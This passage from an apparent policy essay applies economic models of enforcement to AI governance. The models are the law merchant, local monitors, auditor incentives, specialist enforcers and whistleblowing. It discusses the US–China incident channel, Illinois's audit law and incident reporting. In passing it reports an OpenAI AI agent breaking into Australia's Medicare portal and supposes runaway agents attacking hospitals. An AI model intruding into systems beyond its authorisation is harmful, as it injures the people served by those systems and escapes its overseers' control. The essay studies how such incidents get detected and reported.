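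The substance was just as open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Bessent said that the dialogue had been established and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

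This is at most a truce in Rawls's sense, since neither country has promised to restrain itself. It may still be useful, because each side would want to know quickly whether an attack on its hospitals was deliberate or came from a runaway agent, even if it did not trust the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

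The next table compares the four efforts of 2026 with the chemical weapons treaty.

| | Does each party gain? | Clear test of a breach | Outside checks | US and China inside | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons treaty | Yes | Yes, with some judgement | Yes | Both | Slow and uncertain |
| September call | Probably | No | Proposed | Neither | None |
| Paris Call | Probably | Planned in part | Promised in part | Neither | None |
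| Ban on AI-designed biological weapons | Probably | Not yet written | Proposed | Unknown | Not yet written |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | No | No | Both | None |

The Paris signatories and the two powers could help each other. Washington and Beijing need a threshold for deciding when to warn each other, and the Paris signatories are trying to work out a common classification of incidents. The two powers could use that classification without joining the declaration or accepting anyone's reasons for it.

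The two governments would still depend on what companies tell them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, points out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote to Australia 83 days after its AI agent broke into the Medicare portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, the White House could not use the hotline until someone told it about the breach.

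## What can do the work when shared opinion cannot?

Institutions can take over some of the steps of enforcement that neighbours handle in a small community. At medieval fairs, a buyer who got bad cloth knew who had sold it to him, but the next buyer did not, so merchants paid someone to keep records and settle disputes. Modern societies have added auditors, regulators and courts. Governments have the same problem with AI incidents when they rely on companies to report them.

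### A judge without police

From about the eleventh century, European merchants had their own commercial law, the law merchant. Private judges, who were merchants themselves, applied it. They could order a cheat to pay his victim, but had little power over him once he had gone home. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) explains why he might pay anyway.

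In their model, traders play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every period and never meet anyone twice. They know nothing of one another's past, so nobody has a reason to be honest, however patient he is. A judge changes this in five steps:

1. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a fee to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
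3. A trader who has been honest and whose partner cheated him can bring a case at his own expense, but only if he paid the fee.
4. The judge orders the cheat to pay the victim.
5. If the cheat refuses, the judge records this and tells anyone who asks.

Honest traders refuse to deal with a man who has an unpaid judgment, so he pays to stay in business. The judge handles the second and third steps of enforcement, deciding who cheated and passing on the news, while the traders still do the punishing.

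The award has to be neither too small nor too large. Let J be the award, F the fee and A the victim's cost of bringing a case. G is again the cheat's extra gain and δ the discount factor. If no value is lost when the money changes hands, the system works when:

**max{G, A} ≤ J ≤ (1−F)δ/(1−δ)**

If J were smaller than G, a trader could cheat, pay the award and still come out ahead. If J were smaller than A, victims would not bring cases. If J were larger than the right-hand side, which is the value of all future honest trade after fees, a cheat would rather leave the trade than pay. With G at 1, F at 0.1 and A at 0.5, a suitable award exists if δ is at least 0.53. That is close to the 0.5 needed when everyone sees everything, and it does not rise with the number of traders.

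If a trader skipped the fee and left others to find out who the cheats are, his partner would know that the trader could not bring a case, and would cheat him. The rule in step 3 therefore prevents second-order free riding.

Milgrom and colleagues also consider corrupt judges. A judge might demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to invent an unpaid judgment against him. The trader has good reason to refuse if he expects one bribe to lead to demands for more, and if he refuses, the judge loses a fee. It seems harder to stop a cheat from paying the judge to hide a real judgment, because both of them gain.

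The model draws on the Champagne fairs in France, which dominated western Europe's international trade around 1200. Officials controlled who could enter, so a merchant could assume that anyone he met there had no unsettled judgments. Edwards and Ogilvie, who also doubted that the Maghribi traders' coalition existed, argue that the fairs depended more on public authorities than on private judges.

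The model also has only one judge and one set of records, but a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and then return to Champagne with his reputation intact. States eventually took over enforcement, and Milgrom and colleagues think the main reason was that it was cheaper. A state can seize a cheat's property or jail him, so traders no longer have to pay to check on everyone they meet.

### Ratings on eBay

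The auction site eBay relied on traders to provide the records, and sellers could retaliate against buyers who gave them bad ratings. In terms of the law merchant, this raised A, the cost of bringing a case, and the buyer received no award to make up for it. eBay's 2008 rule against retaliation lowered A, but it also prevented honest sellers from using ratings to warn one another about dishonest buyers.

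As eBay grew, ratings were not enough to control fraud, and the company had to add more formal controls. *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit, 2004) quotes Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive at the time, who had expected fraud to become a problem once the site was more like New York City than Los Gatos, a small town in California.

Ratings would be even less useful for most AI safety norms. Unlike an eBay buyer who receives a broken camera, a chatbot's user cannot see that its developer skipped a test.

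### Local monitors who share their news

A large market can also divide the work of watching its traders. Dixit again places the traders around a circle, where those further away, physically or culturally, take more effort to monitor. Local monitors each watch one stretch of the circle and report any cheating to a central office, which tells the other monitors.

With suitable units, one monitor who watches a circle of length S has a cost of S²/4. If n monitors divide the circle, each watches a stretch of S/n. Each also has to exchange messages with the centre, at a cost of S because a larger circle has a more distant centre. The total is:

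**S²/(4n) + nS**

This is lowest when n is about half the square root of S.

| Length of the circle | Cost with one monitor | Best number of local monitors | Cost with local monitors and a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **4** | 1 | 8 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 5 | **1,000** |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10 | **8,000** |

The central office saves a great deal in a large market if messages stay simple, but in a small market it is just an extra expense. The world's diamond exchanges keep their messages simple. Each exchange judges its own cases and sends the others little more than a defaulter's name and photograph.

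For AI, the local monitors could be national regulators or AI safety institutes. The evidence of a skipped test is in the developer's offices, so the monitor in the developer's country is best placed to find it, even if the harm happens elsewhere. Dixit warns that local monitors may favour their compatriots, and suggests letting a foreign observer attend the proceedings or giving outsiders a right of appeal. The Trump administration's anger at European fines suggests that an American monitor might be under pressure to favour American developers.

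Dixit also assumes that everyone knows what counts as cheating, though he admits that this is often ambiguous in practice. A warning from one country's regulator is of limited use to a regulator in another country with different rules.

### Who pays the auditor?

Auditors can see inside a company, so auditing can fix the first step of enforcement, noticing the breach. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose business if they report something unwelcome. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India.

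Since 1996, regulations there had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants could buy a favourable report for less than the measurements would have cost.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. During the two-year experiment, one group kept the old system and the other had auditors whose income did not depend on the plants.

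| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Typical fee per plant | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor's readings | Very few | Another team re-measured a random 20% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

In the second year, the new system also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

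According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure or cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Better information made these existing penalties a greater threat.

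Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depended on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, for example, the auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Audits for AI developers

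Illinois has adopted something closer to Gujarat's old system. In July 2026 it became the first American state to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits, which begin in 2028, will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which the law also requires it to publish. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full report, and the public will receive a redacted summary.

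But CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that developers will employ the auditors. Amendments to the bill clarified who is qualified to audit and what an audit should cover, which may help, though Gujarat also had rules on auditors' qualifications. The White House Accord likewise lets each company choose its auditor.

AI audits also lack an agreed measure. Gujarat set a limit for each pollutant, so a second team could repeat the auditor's test. TechNet, an industry group, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach subjective judgements about safety without national standards. A state could have a second team repeat some tests on the same version of a model, but the teams might still disagree about whether the results were acceptable. And if a company writes in its framework only that it "may consider" delaying a dangerous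 model, an auditor can hardly find that it violated the framework.

Two bills introduced in California in 2025 proposed ways to control the people who do the checking. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency that would also take complaints about them. This would give auditors a record to protect, as the diamond dealers' notice boards do for dealers. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers as safe, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm. In American negligence cases, a jury often decides whether a company took reasonable care, so the bill would have moved some of that judgement from ordinary citizens to specialists. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, the most lenient might attract the most customers.

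Some start-ups think audits will cost too much. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called them an "expensive requirement" for small companies, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The Illinois audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so few start-ups will need one soon.

The Illinois law closely follows earlier ones in California and New York. New York's RAISE Act also makes developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Together, the states' laws come close to a single American standard. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI called them the beginnings of a "de facto national framework" and published a matching set of policies. The laws cover any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can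 use.

The three states' rules do not match Europe's, however. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU's threshold is 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the American one, so a regulator in Brussels could not count on an Illinois audit to find that model's faults. President Trump has also issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI, which could make it harder to extend the American standard.

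### Leaving punishment to specialists

When auditors find a breach, someone still has to punish it. A community can leave this to police or regulators alone, or have its members punish the offender too. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018) ask which arrangement gets people to cooperate most.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that using every available punishment can backfire, because enforcers also need a reason to do their job. In their model, an enforcer benefits when others cooperate, and everyone stops cooperating if he fails to punish an offender. He will therefore put effort into punishing only up to the value he places on future cooperation. If members also respond to each offence by withdrawing their cooperation for a while, he gains less from future cooperation and will do less to protect it.

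For example, suppose an enforcer gains 1 in each period that the community cooperates, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Future cooperation is worth 9 to him, so he will spend up to 9 on punishing an offender. If everyone also stops cooperating for three periods after an offence, the future is worth only 6.6 to him, while the offender loses an extra 2.4. The next table shows the offender's total loss.

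| Offender's loss for each unit the enforcer spends | Enforcer punishes alone | Community also stops cooperating for three periods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | **27** | 22.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | **5.7** |

Enforcers should work alone when they are effective. Otherwise, the community should join in. When it does, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find two methods that are better than a general collapse of cooperation. The offender can make amends by contributing more than the others for one period, or the others can exclude him and keep cooperating among themselves.

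Specialist enforcers also make mistakes less dangerous. If one wrong move can end cooperation, as under Kandori's original contagion strategy, a 1% chance of a mistake is a serious threat. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if a member errs and the enforcer then fails to respond properly. If each has a 1% chance of error, that happens about one time in 10,000.

By this reasoning, regulators should be able to handle a large developer mostly on their own, because it has offices, bank accounts and a business to lose. Regulators are much less effective against someone who runs an undressing website anonymously, so app stores, hosting companies and payment firms need to help by excluding the offender. The argument against combining penalties with exclusion is weaker when customers leave a developer after a fine, because their leaving does not usually reduce what the regulator gains from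 doing its job.

A community with enforcers still relies on opinion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model enforcers who are kept honest by the threat that members will stop cooperating, and suggest that a more realistic model would have senior officials discipline junior ones and the public discipline those at the top.

In Illinois, only the elected attorney general can seek civil penalties under the new AI law, and private citizens cannot sue. If the attorney general ignores a bad audit, voters can elect someone else, but they first have to learn about the audit from a redacted summary.

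The penalties are also small. The maximum is $3 million per violation, which is less than 0.6% of yearly revenue for any developer large enough to need an audit. A developer that saved $10 million by skipping a test would still gain after paying one maximum penalty. The law would deter it only if the attorney general found several violations, or if customers and investors reacted to the news.

### Punishing a broken promise

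The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against some broken safety promises without a law specific to AI, because federal law already forbids companies from deceiving consumers. A company may break that law if it publishes a safety promise that misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC can therefore make a voluntary commitment more like a legal duty.

The FTC has limited power over a first offence. It usually seeks an order setting rules for the company's conduct, and can ask for heavy penalties if the company breaks that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order on users' privacy.

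A company can also avoid trouble by promising less, as xAI did when it weakened its framework. If the FTC strictly punished broken promises but had no power to require any, other developers might weaken theirs too. Illinois partly deals with this by requiring large developers to publish a framework. From 2027 it also bans them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow the framework.

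The FTC still depends on employees, customers or researchers to notice that a company's conduct does not match its words. It also depends on politics, since the president appoints its commissioners. Laws on misleading customers differ between countries, so a vague safety promise might count as deception in one and harmless advertising in another.

### Laws that people will not help to enforce

When people disagree about what counts as a breach, a law can settle the question, which is the second step of enforcement, but officials rarely see breaches themselves. In 2014 figures cited in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017), tips first exposed 42.2% of fraud cases and law enforcement agencies only 2.2%.

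Acemoglu and Jackson model people who choose how far to go in a harmful activity, such as evading tax, and then work with a partner. Partners get on best when they behave alike. If a law sets a limit, a law-abiding person gains by reporting a partner who exceeds it, because the partner then has to cut back to the limit. A lawbreaker keeps quiet, since an investigation would probably expose him too.

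A simplified example shows why the same law can succeed in one place and fail in another. Let e be the chance that officials catch a lawbreaker by themselves and s the share of people who keep the law. If law-abiding partners always report, a lawbreaker's chance of getting caught is:

**e + (1−e)s**

With e at 5%, the chance of being fined for breaking the law is 81% if four fifths of people obey it, but only 24% if one fifth do. If the fine is three times what a person gains by breaking the law, a lawbreaker should expect to lose in the first case and gain in the second. The turning point is about 30% compliance. Below that, each new lawbreaker makes it safer for others to break the law too.

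A law that suddenly bans what most people do can therefore cause widespread lawbreaking, whereas tightening the law gradually may keep enough people supporting it. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of smoking bans, which began in places such as restaurants and cinemas and later spread to offices as people's views of smoking changed. Abrupt change can also succeed, though. They acknowledge that civil rights laws quickly changed what white Southerners in the United States considered acceptable.

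An unpopular law can also make other laws harder to enforce. Suppose a government made it a crime to use any AI model without strict filters, and many chemistry students broke the law because the filters blocked their homework. If one of them saw someone on a forum asking how to make nerve gas, he might not report it, because the police could then ask what he was doing there. If the law banned only help with weapons, he could report it safely.

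Acemoglu and Jackson add that reporting works poorly when lawbreakers deal mainly with one another, as smugglers do. People who share tools that digitally undress people in photographs are in a similar position. A woman whose photograph is altered has good reason to report them, but she may never see the result. Differing laws also hinder reporting, because a witness may live in a country where making such pictures is legal and have nobody to report them to.

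Rules on developers face less public resistance. The Illinois House passed its AI bill 110 to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most Americans want companies to do more about safety. This may be partly because the law requires little that leading developers had not already promised. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania described many of its requirements as modest and called transparency, testing and auditing "foundational safeguards".

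### Reporting an accident

From 2028, large developers will have to report critical safety incidents to Illinois officials within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Australia might not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner under such a deadline, even if the breach had counted as a critical incident, because OpenAI or the Illinois officials would still have had to pass on the news.

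Under the law merchant, the victim brings the case, but after an AI accident the developer may be the only one who knows, so the law relies on developers to report their own accidents. Suppose that reporting an accident would cost a developer $5 million in lost business. If it hides the accident and is found out, it loses $20 million in business and pays a $3 million penalty. It will report only if the chance of discovery is at least 22%. Without the penalty, that threshold would be 25%, so the penalty makes little difference.

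Employees can make more of a difference. If ten of them know about the accident and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one will is 40%. Illinois will require large developers to set up anonymous internal channels for reporting concerns and forbid them to retaliate against whistleblowers.

These protections help only if employees think the accident is serious and that hiding it is wrong. A company can also make a report less likely by telling fewer employees about the accident. If only three people know, the chance that someone reports it falls to 14%, and the company in the example does better by keeping quiet.
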